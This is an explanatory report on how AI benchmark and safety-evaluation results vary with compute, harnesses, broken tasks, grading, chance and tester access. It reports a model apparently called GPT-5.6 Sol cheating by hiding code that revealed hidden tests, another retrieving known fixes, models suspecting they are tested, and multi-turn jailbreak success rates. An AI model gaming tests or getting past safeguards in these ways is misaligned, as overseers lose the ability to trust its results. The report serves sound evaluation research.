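Up to about three times the recommended amount, extra resources mostly prevented crashes. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but scores changed no more than chance could explain, because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Resources beyond that amount made the test easier. Between three times the recommended amount and no limit, errors fell by another 1.6 percentage points, while the success rate rose by almost 4. In total, the model scored 6 percentage points higher with no limit than with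 the strictest one.

Giving models more computing resources helps some more than others. In one task, which involves fitting a statistical network, some models start by installing a large set of data-science software. Under a tight memory limit, they run out of memory before they start writing the solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and never reach the limit. The limit therefore affects whether the test favours models that use little memory or models that make good use of heavy tools.

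The effect was much smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory added 1.54 points over 227 problems with ten attempts each. Anthropic also noticed, but did not measure, that scores varied with the time of day, probably because its servers were busier at some hours. It recommends that benchmarks set both a guaranteed amount of memory and a higher cut-off for each task, close enough together that scores at the two levels differ by no more than chance. It advises readers to be sceptical of leads below 3 points on tests of this kind until testers do this.

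Access to information can affect scores more than memory does. SWE-bench Pro takes its tasks from past changes to real software projects, so the correct fix is often in the project's history or on the internet. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, found that Claude Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved the fix instead of working it out in 63% of its successful solutions. When Cursor blocked access to the history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, so the gap between the two grew from about 12 points to 19.

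The 63% figure makes the problem look worse than it was. If Opus could have solved none of those tasks without looking up the answers, its score would have dropped to about 32%. It evidently could solve most of them, unless it was still looking up the answers somehow.

### What to do with an attempt that cheated

Cursor could close the loophole and run the test again. METR faced a harder problem with GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, because it had to decide how to count attempts in which the model had cheated. METR (2026) uses "cheating" to mean reward hacking and any strategy that the task forbids. In one case, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions, and this code revealed information about the hidden tests. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness.

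The same attempts gave three different time horizons, depending on how METR treated the cheating:

- 11.3 hours if it counted as failure, which is METR's usual rule (95% confidence interval: 5 to 40 hours).
- 71 hours if METR discarded those attempts (13 to 11,400 hours).
- Over 270 hours if it counted as success.

None of these treatments is satisfactory. When a model copies the answer, the attempt doesn't show whether it could have done the work, so counting the attempt as either a failure or a success rests on an assumption. Discarding such attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which is why the interval is so wide.

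The choice also affects Sol's ranking. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. Taken at face value, the 270-hour figure would put it far ahead of both.

METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. METR also believes that the harness's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. Two testers with the same rule for cheating could therefore still find different amounts of it.

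### Scores that count different things

In ARC Prize's results, Astra's score of 62.7% measures how efficiently it played, not the share of games it solved. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with a human baseline, so a model could finish every game and still score well below 100% if it took many unnecessary actions.

This also leads to two very different human figures. ARC Prize reports that humans can solve 100% of the games, while OpenAI estimates from the official logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public ones. Sol's score of 38.3% on the public games is far below the 100% but within 10 points of the 48%, which is the only one of the two figures on the same scale as Sol's score.

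Partial credit causes a similar problem. On a test of computer use such as OSWorld 2.0, an evaluator can count only completed tasks or give credit for each part of a task. Suppose there are ten tasks with five steps each. Model C completes four steps of every task, while Model D completes five tasks and no steps of the others. With partial credit, C scores 80% and D scores 50%. Without it, C scores 0% and D still scores 50%. Somebody who wants an assistant to take over whole jobs should prefer D, but if one developer published C's 80% and another published D's 50%, C would look better.

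Scorers also need to decide what counts as evidence that a task is finished. In its guidance for engineers, Anthropic gives the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight. The outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database, so a grader that reads only the agent's last message would give credit even if no reservation had been made.

### When the test itself is wrong

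So far the tasks have stayed the same, but benchmarks contain mistakes, and correcting them changes the test.

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard coding test. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems. It chose problems that models often failed, because those were the most likely to be faulty. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had test cases that rejected correct solutions. That is at least 82 problems, or about 16% of the whole benchmark.

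OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, then audited that benchmark too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated those tasks, with a researcher making the final decision, and five software engineers reviewed each one separately. The review by the agents and researcher found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the public tasks), and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

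Some of the faulty tests lower scores by requiring details missing from the instructions, so that correct solutions fail, while others raise scores by checking too little, so that incomplete solutions pass. The engineers found this second fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents found it in 4.1%.

The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Tests that check too little could explain some of those passes. A model that had seen or looked up the original fix could also meet unstated requirements. Near the top of this benchmark, a higher score may therefore partly reflect how well a model copes with broken tasks.

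The June 2026 version of Epoch AI's FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The hardest tier now has 43 problems, down from the original 50. This version, version 2, is a different test from the old one, so readers need the version number to know which test a FrontierMath score comes from.

### How much of a four-point lead could be luck

Two laboratories that matched every condition would still get different scores by chance. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts on SWE-bench Verified from three models in two harnesses. The score for the same setup varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which single run they picked. Scores varied even at a temperature of zero.

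A test also contains only a sample of the tasks it could have contained. Suppose laboratory A's 62% and laboratory B's 58% each come from 200 tasks, with one attempt per task. The standard error of a score is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the score and n is the number of tasks, so it is about 3.4 percentage points for A and 3.5 for B.

If the laboratories used separate sets of tasks, the standard error of the difference is √(3.43² + 3.49²), or about 4.9 points. A's observed lead is 4 points, with a 95% confidence interval (±1.96 standard errors) of about −5.6 to +13.6, so B's model could easily be the better one.

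If both models attempted the same 200 tasks, the comparison is more precise, because tasks that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. With a correlation of 0.6 between their results, the variance of the difference falls by 2 × 0.6 × 3.43 × 3.49, which reduces the standard error to about 3.1 points. The interval then runs from about −2.1 to +10.1, which still includes zero.

With that correlation, both models solve about 101 of the 200 tasks and both fail about 61. Those 162 tasks provide no evidence about which model is better. Of the remaining 38, A alone solves 23 and B alone solves 15. Tossing a fair coin 38 times gives a split at least that uneven about one time in four.

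A four-point lead would just meet the usual 95% standard with roughly 1,150 tasks per laboratory if the laboratories used separate sets, but with only about 460 if they shared one. The smaller number is enough only if the laboratories publish results task by task. If they publish only the two percentages, readers cannot calculate the correlation and have to use the wider interval. Running each task several times reduces the effect of chance on individual attempts, but it doesn't make a set of 200 tasks more representative.

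All of this covers chance alone. As Anthropic points out, differences in computing resources come on top of the statistical error.

### From one prompt to a conversation

Many safety tests send a model one harmful request and record whether it refuses, but real attackers keep trying after a refusal. The networking and security company Cisco tested 15 models with both single prompts and attacks over several turns, and recorded the attack success rate, the share of attacks that got a harmful answer. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that the tests included roughly 30,000 single prompts and nearly 7,000 multi-turn attacks.

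GPT-5.4 failed on 2.74% of single-prompt attacks and 24.68% of multi-turn attacks. Gemini 3 Pro's failure rate rose from about 18% to 73%, while the rate for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite fell from 34.05% to 7.89%, the lowest multi-turn rate of any model tested. A buyer who saw only the single-prompt results would think GPT-5.4 much safer than Nova 2 Lite, but the multi-turn results reverse that ranking.

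Nova's result is odd because an attacker with several turns can always stop after the first. The two tests probably differed in more than length, for example in the requests or the style of attack. Cisco's figures are good evidence that the two kinds of test rank models differently, but weaker evidence that the extra turns cause the difference.

The multi-turn attacks succeeded against Grok 4.1 Fast 88% of the time with its reasoning mode off, which is the default, and roughly half as often with it on.

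In November 2026, Anthropic published recommendations that address several of these problems. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) observes that "safer than its predecessor" only means that a model did better on tests somebody built. Business Standard reports that the company wants evaluators to:

- begin with a clearly defined question about the behaviour they are testing;
- involve experts in the subject, such as psychologists or biologists, who can judge what a good response looks like;
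- test whole conversations, with a second AI model playing the user and reacting to what the tested model says;
- fail the model if it gives an inappropriate response at any point in the conversation;
- count needless refusals too, as in its advice on wellbeing tests;
- use new and varied questions, so that a model cannot pass by recognising them.

In Anthropic's example of a conversation that goes wrong, a user gradually presents a romance scam as help for a widowed relative. Each question seems harmless, and the purpose is clear only from the whole exchange.

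These tests would be more realistic but harder to compare. If a model has a 2% chance of a bad response at each turn, and the turns are independent, it fails about 10% of five-turn conversations and 33% of twenty-turn ones. The number of turns therefore has to be the same for every model. A simulated user also reacts differently to different answers, so no two models get quite the same conversation. Evaluators can use the same model to play the user, with the same instructions and number of turns, and average the results over many conversations.

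Evaluators must also choose which safeguards to leave on. In December 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis launched a safety index covering requests almost everyone would condemn, such as those concerning child abuse or weapons of mass destruction. According to its *Toward a safer future* (2026), the company tests proprietary models through their makers' own services, but runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers, which are separate filters that catch harmful requests or answers. Leaving out the classifiers makes sense for measuring what a determined attacker could do, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without them. The resulting score is less useful to a company that plans to run the same model behind a good filter.

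The index combines the refusal rate on harmful requests with the answer rate on harmless ones, and gives refusals more weight. The choice of weights can change which model ranks higher. Suppose model A refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones, while model B refuses 85% and answers 95%. With equal weights, A scores 82.5 and B scores 90. If refusals count for 80% of the score, A scores 90 and B scores 87. Publishing both rates lets readers apply their own weights.

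It is harder to know whether any of these results carry over to ordinary use. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of the non-profit Redwood Research calls it "very difficult" to ensure that results are informative beyond the tested settings. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of whether models respect warnings, in tests and in comparable cases from real use. Models that often reasoned about what a test was meant to measure respected warnings more often in real use than in the test, so the test underestimated how often they did so. But models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use. If this pattern holds more widely, safety tests may be more reliable for ranking models than for estimating how often they misbehave.

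### Changing the grader

Evaluators increasingly use another AI model to judge whether each answer was harmful. According to Business Standard, Anthropic warns that these AI judges can overlook harmful information and favour longer answers or models from their own developer. They may also pass an answer because it contains a warning, even though harmful instructions follow.

Using the same judge for every model does not remove these biases. A judge from laboratory A may favour A's model every time, and repeating the test would only make the wrong result look more certain. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic recommends checking AI graders against human experts. This check should cover answers from every model in the comparison, because a judge's scores can match the experts' scores well for one model's style and badly for another's.

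Human graders also disagree. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* reports on a simulation by Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology. The researchers calibrated it with five sets of real ratings on subjects such as toxicity and chatbot safety. They created pairs of models in which one was worse by a known amount, and checked with which rating schemes they could reliably detect the difference. The usual one to five raters per item were often too few, and capturing the range of opinion generally took more than ten. If only the majority verdict matters, the same budget is better spent on more items with a few raters each.

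### What to fix and what to report

Some conditions change what the model does during the test, and others only change how people count it afterwards.

Conditions of the first kind have to be the same for every model in a ranking, because evaluators can't correct for their effects afterwards. For example, nobody can work out Astra's score with preserved reasoning from its score without it. These conditions include the version of the tasks, the harness, the token budget, the memory and time limits, internet access and the safeguards. For conversations, they also include the simulated user and the number of turns. Since a harness may suit some models better than others, evaluators should ideally run each model both in a shared harness and in the one its developer recommends. A large difference between the two results suggests that the ranking depends on the harness.

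For the second kind, a clear report is enough if it includes the result of every attempt. Readers can then remove tasks that turn out to be broken, apply a different rule for partial credit or refusals, change the weights and calculate the error of a paired comparison. If the transcripts are available, they can also use a different grader. METR could give three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol because it had recorded which attempts involved cheating. But no scoring rule could show what Sol would have done in those attempts if it hadn't cheated.

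Publishing transcripts can reveal a private test's questions or show attackers what works. An evaluator with either concern can still publish one line per attempt, with a code number in place of the task. Readers can then redo every calculation except the grading.

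## The same tests run by several organisations

Even when two organisations copy each other's settings as closely as they can, they will get somewhat different scores for the same model. Chemistry laboratories have the same problem and measure it with interlaboratory comparisons. An organiser sends identical samples, for example of drinking water, to many laboratories, each laboratory measures its sample several times, and the organiser compares the results. The AI equivalent would be several organisations each running the same test several times on the same model.

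### How far apart two laboratories can be

Results vary for two reasons. A laboratory's own results change a little each time it repeats a test, even if it alters nothing. The laboratories' averages also differ, because of differences in software, equipment or habits that nobody thought to write down. If these two kinds of variation are independent, their squares add up:

total² = within² + between²

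Suppose the standard deviation is 2 points within a laboratory and 5 points between laboratories. The total standard deviation is √(2² + 5²), or about 5.4 points. The difference between single results from two laboratories then has a standard deviation of √2 × 5.4, or about 7.6 points. If the models are equally good, 95% of such differences will be smaller than 1.96 × 7.6, or about 15 points. If laboratory A reports 62% for its model and laboratory B reports 58% for its own, the gap would have to be almost four times as wide to be good evidence that A's model is better. If one laboratory had tested both models, a gap of about 5.5 points would have been enough.

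Repeating the test hardly helps. If each laboratory averages ten runs, the variation within laboratories falls from 2 points to 0.6, but the gap still has to be about 14 points. Having both laboratories test both models works much better. If A's methods add 5 points to every score, the 5 points cancel out when A subtracts one model's score from the other's. A lead of about 4 points, averaged over the two laboratories, would then be enough. This works only if A's methods raise both models' scores equally, but a harness often suits one model better.

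To estimate the variation between laboratories, the organiser takes the variance of their averages and subtracts the part that comes from variation within them. If each laboratory does four runs and the standard deviation within laboratories is 2, that part is 2²/4 = 1. If the variance of the averages is 26, the standard deviation between laboratories is then √(26 − 1) = 5. An estimate from two or three laboratories is very rough.

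The figures of 2 and 5 are illustrative, and real figures for AI tests are hard to find. Variation between laboratories is probably larger for agents than for simple questions. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that testing whole systems or groups of agents instead of single models introduces "a lot more sources of variance".

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

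In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, and on 27 August they published the results alongside the results for their own models. The tests covered Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

Both companies relaxed some of the safety filters that operate outside the model, because these would have interrupted the tests. The models could still refuse requests, as they were trained to. The testers used developer interfaces, so the results don't describe products such as ChatGPT, which can have extra instructions and filters.

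OpenAI (2025) tested the Claude models in four areas:

- Conflicting instructions: the Claude models were the best of the six at following the developer's rules when a user tried to override them, slightly ahead of o3.
- Jailbreaks: they generally resisted these less well than o3 and o4-mini did. In one scenario they were level with o3 after OpenAI allowed for mistakes by the automatic grader.
- Hallucination, or making up facts: they refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made up more.
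- Scheming, which covers deceptive behaviour in pursuit of a goal: Sonnet 4 and o3 had the lowest rates.

The ranking of models on hallucination can depend on whether the tester divides wrong answers by all questions or only by the questions answered. Suppose model C refuses 70 of 100 questions and gets 15 of the other 30 wrong, while model D refuses 10 and gets 36 of the other 90 wrong. C has a lower error rate than D across all questions (15% to 36%), but a higher one across the questions each model answered (50% to 40%).

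*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's half of the exercise, which tested for tendencies such as flattering users, helping with misuse, and leaking information to expose wrongdoing. The researchers used a Claude model as an automated auditor. Starting from 250 short prompts, it invented scenarios and held long conversations with each model, and another Claude model scored the transcripts. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated with clearly harmful requests more readily than the researchers expected, and every model except o3 flattered users to some degree. Overall, o3 did as well as the Claude models or better. The researchers say the same of o4-mini in their summary, but in their more detailed account of the auditor's conversations they describe it as worse on many measures.

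Neither company claimed to have produced a precise ranking. OpenAI wrote that it was "not aiming for exact, apples-to-apples comparisons", because each company had better access to its own models and knew them better. Bowman and colleagues gave similar reasons. They also considered the absolute values of their scores meaningless, because the scores depended heavily on a fairly arbitrary set of starting prompts, but they thought that clear differences between models generally reflected real differences in behaviour.

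Other details of the tests support this caution:

- OpenAI usually tested the Claude models with reasoning switched on, while Anthropic switched it off for the conversations with its auditor. "Claude Opus 4" therefore refers to different setups in the two reports.
- People had developed OpenAI's attacks for the test of conflicting instructions by probing particular models of OpenAI's, and OpenAI replayed the same attacks on Claude. Claude may have had weaknesses that these attacks never touched, so its lead over o3 is weak evidence.
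- Anthropic had to leave out OpenAI's o3-pro, which didn't work with its testing tools, and any test that required a model's private reasoning.

The two companies ran no tests in common, so the exercise can't show how much a score depends on which laboratory runs the test. Its broad findings are more useful, because two rivals using different tests both found o3 among the safest models. Each company also reported areas in which the other's models did better than its own, which it had no commercial reason to invent.

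### The institutes' joint exercises

Government institutes have gone further in sharing the tests themselves. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in November 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes, held its first joint exercise that month. The second, in February 2025, tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

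The third exercise, also in 2025, tested agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. It had two parts, one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and the other on cyberattacks (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*). The institutes mainly wanted to learn about testing methods, and they did not name the models.

#### Fraud and leaks in nine languages

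For the first part, the institutes translated 156 tasks and the simulated tools from English into eight other languages. Singapore ran all the tests. The other institutes then graded the transcripts, each covering one to three languages.

Model A passed about 46% of the tasks on average and Model B about 23%. The averages for single languages ranged from roughly 33% to 57% for A and from 14% to 35% for B. These differences between languages have several possible causes besides the models:

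- Different people graded different languages. Some graders forced borderline cases into "pass" or "fail", while others readily marked them as impossible to assess. They also disagreed about what was harmful, for example whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Australia, Japan and South Korea checked Singapore's grading of the English results, but the other languages had no such check by several institutes.
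- Translators sometimes changed a name in a task but not in the matching tool, so the tool failed.
- Singapore ran each combination of model and language only once. A difference of 2 percentage points corresponds to about three tasks.

The pass rate also mixed safety with ability. An agent could fail by leaking a password, or by being unable to use the tools it needed for a harmless task. In English, agents failed to carry out roughly 30% of the harmless tasks. An institute that counted only harmful actions as failures would have reported that the models were much safer, based on the same transcripts.

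The exercise also compared two AI judges with the human graders. *International joint testing exercise*, a summary by the UK's AI Security Institute, gives average disagreement rates of about 23% for one judge and 28% for the other. On one set of 156 tasks, a 23% rate would be about 36 disagreements. The judges were usually more lenient than people. In one transcript, a judge recognised that the agent had begun a harmful task but still recorded an outright refusal. Both judges were stricter than people on the Mandarin results, however, so subtracting a fixed number of points would not correct for their leniency.

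#### Three institutes run the same cyber tests

The second part came closer to an interlaboratory comparison. The UK institute, the EU AI Office and Australia ran two models on Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking puzzles, and Intercode, which has 79 easier ones. They first agreed on a baseline setup with the same tools, ten attempts per task, a limit of 2.5 million tokens and a temperature of 0.7. Each institute then changed different settings to see which affected the results.

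Most changes to the test setup made little difference. The institutes found no statistically significant effect from changing the prompts or removing single tools, and doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes. The choice of benchmark mattered most. In one set of baseline runs, Model E succeeded in about 68% of attempts on Intercode and 11% on Cybench.

Temperature was an exception for one model. Seah and colleagues found that Model E did worse at high temperatures, while Model F hardly changed. (The UK institute's summary reverses the two names.) The likely reason is that only Model F had additional settings that prevented it from choosing improbable words. The models were therefore tested under different conditions, even though the institutes had given both the same temperature.

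The test environment caused some of the failures. In Intercode's task 79, the instructions named a file "encrypt.txt" when its real name was "encrypt.py", and this caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of such problems in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. Stronger models could probably have worked around many of these problems, but the scores may still be too low, especially for Model F. Comparing results between institutes can't detect a faulty task that they all share, because their results will agree and still be wrong.

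The institutes' main analysis also did not measure variation between institutes, because it had terms for the benchmark, task, model and settings but not for the institute that ran the test. The baseline runs were the best place to look for this variation, because each institute changed different settings afterwards.

The network doesn't appear to have held a fourth joint exercise in 2026. It concentrated on written guidance instead, and UK AISI (2026) announced its first best-practice document after a July meeting in Seoul. In a useful next exercise, about six or more institutes would each run the same test on the same model several times, without discussing the results, and publish all their scores.

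### One tester for every model

If one organisation tests all the models, variation between laboratories doesn't affect the ranking. Stanford's HELM Safety project did this in November 2024 with five public safety benchmarks and 24 models. In *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues first checked which models already had results on those benchmarks, published by the models' developers or the benchmarks' creators. Of the 120 combinations of model and benchmark, only 17 had a full result, and another nine had one for an older version of the model. Thirteen models had no results.

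HELM Safety ran all of its benchmarks on every model itself. The benchmarks cover social bias, plainly harmful requests, jailbreaks, attacks written by human testers, and refusals of safe requests that sound dangerous. Another language model graded the answers on every benchmark except the bias test, so the comparison has the weaknesses of automatic judges.

HELM Safety's five original benchmarks were all public by early 2024, so newer models could have seen the questions in training. None tests an agent on long tasks that require tools. HELM Safety's approach is therefore more useful than its original questions for comparing current models.

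Newer projects keep the questions secret. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. The data company Scale AI developed it with CAISSI, the new name of the United States testing centre CAISI, and ran it on about 30 models. The best model answered roughly 67% of the questions correctly. Models still answered most of the questions they recognised as potentially dangerous. NIST also launched a programme in July 2026 that runs submitted models on hidden datasets and scores them with common metrics, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*.

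The UK institute has used one of its cyber ranges to compare rival companies' models. A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practising attacks, and an agent has to complete 32 steps to finish this one. In April 2026, the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had finished it in 3 of 10 runs. In May, it reported 6 of 10 for a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview and 3 of 10 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

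The newer Mythos checkpoint finished 6 of its 10 runs and the older one finished 3 of 10, but ten runs each are too few to establish that the newer one is better. If the two were equally good and the nine successes were distributed between them at random, the older checkpoint would get three or fewer 18.5% of the time. Counting equally uneven results in the other direction, Fisher's exact test gives p ≈ 0.37, so a difference at least this large would appear by chance more than a third of the time. The newer checkpoint would have needed to finish 9 of 10 runs to reach the usual 5% level, since 8 of 10 gives p ≈ 0.07.

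The tie between GPT-5.5 and the older Mythos checkpoint is no more conclusive. For a model that finishes 3 of 10 runs, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is about 7% to 65%. The institute would need at least 40 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 30% and 60%. It could also compare the number of steps completed, because the figures above count a run that stops at step 31 and one that stops at step 3 both as failures.

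Small samples matter less for judging danger than for deciding which company has the better model. Three complete attacks in ten runs are enough to prove that a model can carry out the whole sequence under those conditions.

### When testers get unequal access

A tester can apply the same test to every model only if the developers give it the same access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, divide access into three parts: what testers can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. They propose three levels, each of which includes everything in the level before it:

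| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Ask questions, read the reasoning, switch off filters, and use versions without safety training | System prompt, list of safeguards, outline of the training data | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Train the model further, change how it picks words, and see the probabilities of its words | How the developer ran its own tests | At least 20 business days |
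| AL3 | Inspect and change the model's internal workings | Details of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

The 20-day figure comes from the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which gives that period as appropriate for most evaluations, but testers often get less. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo and the UK institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is too short even for AL1.

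Time matters most in tests of safeguards. Suppose two models have equally weak safeguards, and a tester has a 10% chance each day of finding a way past them. The chance of success is 41% after five days (1 − 0.9⁵) and 88% after twenty. A developer that allows twenty days is therefore more than twice as likely to get a bad report as one that allows five, although its model is no less safe.

Testers also need to know which version they have. Developers may keep changing a model until its release, so a long test can produce results for a version that nobody will use. A short test just before release avoids this but gives the tester less chance to find serious problems. A good compromise would be to start early and repeat the most important tests on the final version.

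The safeguards have to match as well. If A gives the tester a version without safety training and B provides only its public product, B's model may score lower because it refuses dangerous questions that it could answer.

Reasoning traces, which are what a model writes to itself before it answers, help testers understand why it behaved as it did. According to OpenAI, METR and Apollo have had access to such material in evaluations of its models since GPT-5. Apollo read the traces and found that GPT-5.5 often suspected it was being tested. If a rival company withheld its traces, Apollo might see only its model's good behaviour, and that model would look more trustworthy than OpenAI's.

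A developer can also raise its model's score by giving testers information. OpenAI, for example, advises testers on how to get the best performance from its models. Testers who have no such advice for another company's model may underestimate what it can do, even if they use the same tasks and budget.

There are good reasons for some of this inequality. Access to a model's internal workings could help someone steal it, and supervising outsiders takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think that developers can manage most of these risks with technical controls and confidentiality agreements, and that AL2 is already feasible. They don't expect every model to need the same level of access. A minor update may need less scrutiny than a model that is much more capable than its predecessor.

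To rank models, the tester could use only the access that every developer grants, and use any additional access to assess each model separately. Reports should give the time, access and information separately, because a single level can hide important differences. For example, a tester who could train the model further but had only four days with it doesn't fit any of the three levels.

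## Putting different tests on one scale

Even a tester with equal access to every model can't run all of them on every test, and models keep becoming too capable for the tests built for their predecessors. To compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026, or laboratory A's score on one test with laboratory B's on another, readers need a scale that isn't tied to a single test. Researchers have built one such scale from overlapping benchmark scores and another from the time people need to do the tasks given to models. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a third, which measures how well a model predicts text and uses no tasks.

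### Linking tests through the models that took them

If two pupils sit different exams, their marks are hard to compare because one exam may be harder. Item response theory uses each pupil's marks on the exams they sat to estimate every pupil's ability and every exam's difficulty together. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the same idea to AI models. It combines scores from 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) is the technical paper behind it.

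Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the central equation:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as capability passes difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Turning the equation round gives the capability that a score s implies:

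C = D + ln(s / (1 − s)) / α

If the slope is 1, a model that scores 73% on a test of difficulty 0 has an estimated capability of ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1. A model that scores 38% on a test of difficulty 1.5 has an estimated capability of 1.5 + ln(0.38/0.62), which is also about 1. The two models are about equally capable, although the first scored almost twice as high.

The same calculation can reverse the ranking of laboratory A's 62% and laboratory B's 58%. If A used a test of difficulty 0 and B used one of difficulty 1, A's model has a capability of about 0.5 and B's has about 1.3, so B's model is well ahead.

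The tests must overlap because nobody knows their difficulties in advance. The equation contains only the difference between capability, C, and difficulty, D. If A's models took only the first test and B's took only the second, adding 10 to the capability of every B model and to the difficulty of B's test would leave every predicted score the same. The data would fit equally well whether B's models were far ahead of A's or far behind.

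A model's scores on both tests determine their relative difficulty. If it scored 73% on the first and 38% on the second, the second must be about 1.5 units harder, and every other model that took either test then has a place on the scale. This assumes that both slopes are known. If the second test's slope is also unknown, at least two models of different capability must have taken both tests.

An error in a linking model's score can also distort the results of other models. Suppose the linking model had seen some of the second test's questions in training and scored 50% instead of 38%. The second test would then seem only 1 unit harder than the first, and the fit would place every model that took only the second test half a unit too low. With many linking models, one inflated score matters much less.

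#### What a point on the index means

Epoch AI fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as Celsius fixed his scale at the freezing and boiling points of water. Epoch AI reports a 90% interval for every other model, which describes that model's position relative to these two. A ten-point rise is meant to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but because the zero is arbitrary, a model at 150 is not 15% more capable than one at 130.

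The slopes show why a lead in percentage points means different things on different tests. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same estimated difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21:

| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

A lead of 10 percentage points on WeirdML therefore represents as much capability as a lead of 24 on ARC-AGI.

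Scores near 0% or 100% give little information about a model's ability. On a test with ARC-AGI's slope, going from 50% to 51% adds about 0.2 ECI points, while going from 98% to 99% adds more than 3. A single broken question could cause a change that large. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, but it then uses all of that model's scores.

The fit uses all the data together, so adding a benchmark or model can slightly change the values of existing ones, as Epoch AI warns. Two people who quote different values for the same model may therefore both be quoting correctly from different editions.

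### What linking can't repair

The equation corrects for difficulty, but the scores that go into it still come from different harnesses and budgets. Suppose a better harness raises a model's score from 50% to 61%, about as much as changing the harness can raise GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified. If that were the model's only score, it would gain about 2 ECI points on a test with ARC-AGI's slope and almost 6 on one with WeirdML's. Across a dozen benchmarks, such effects partly cancel if they are unrelated, but not if one developer puts more work into its harness on every test.

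Developers also choose which scores to publish. Epoch AI reduces this bias by running some benchmarks itself and collecting results from independent leaderboards, and these scores appear whether they are good or bad. This doesn't correct for developers training for particular benchmarks. Epoch AI reports some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, so the index may understate the gap between open and proprietary models.

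The most serious objection to a single scale is that capability may not be one thing. Suppose model C is good at mathematics and bad at visual puzzles, and model D is the reverse. An index made from eight mathematics tests and two puzzle tests puts C ahead, but swapping those numbers puts D ahead, so the ranking depends on which benchmarks people happened to build.

*A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* takes this objection further by placing human baselines on the same scale as the models. It finds it "arguably quite objectionable" to use a single axis for both, since some benchmarks are trivial for humans and hard for AI. Its alternative gives each test-taker four abilities, which each benchmark can draw on in different proportions. This describes the test-takers better but gives up the single ranking that made the index attractive, because a model can lead on one axis and trail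 on another.

Epoch AI partly addresses this problem by publishing separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model could score 160 in mathematics and 155 overall, for example. The cyber index includes tests that are not in the general one. The separate index is better for judging whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, because a model that specialises in attacks on computer networks could have an unremarkable general score.

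### Hours of human work

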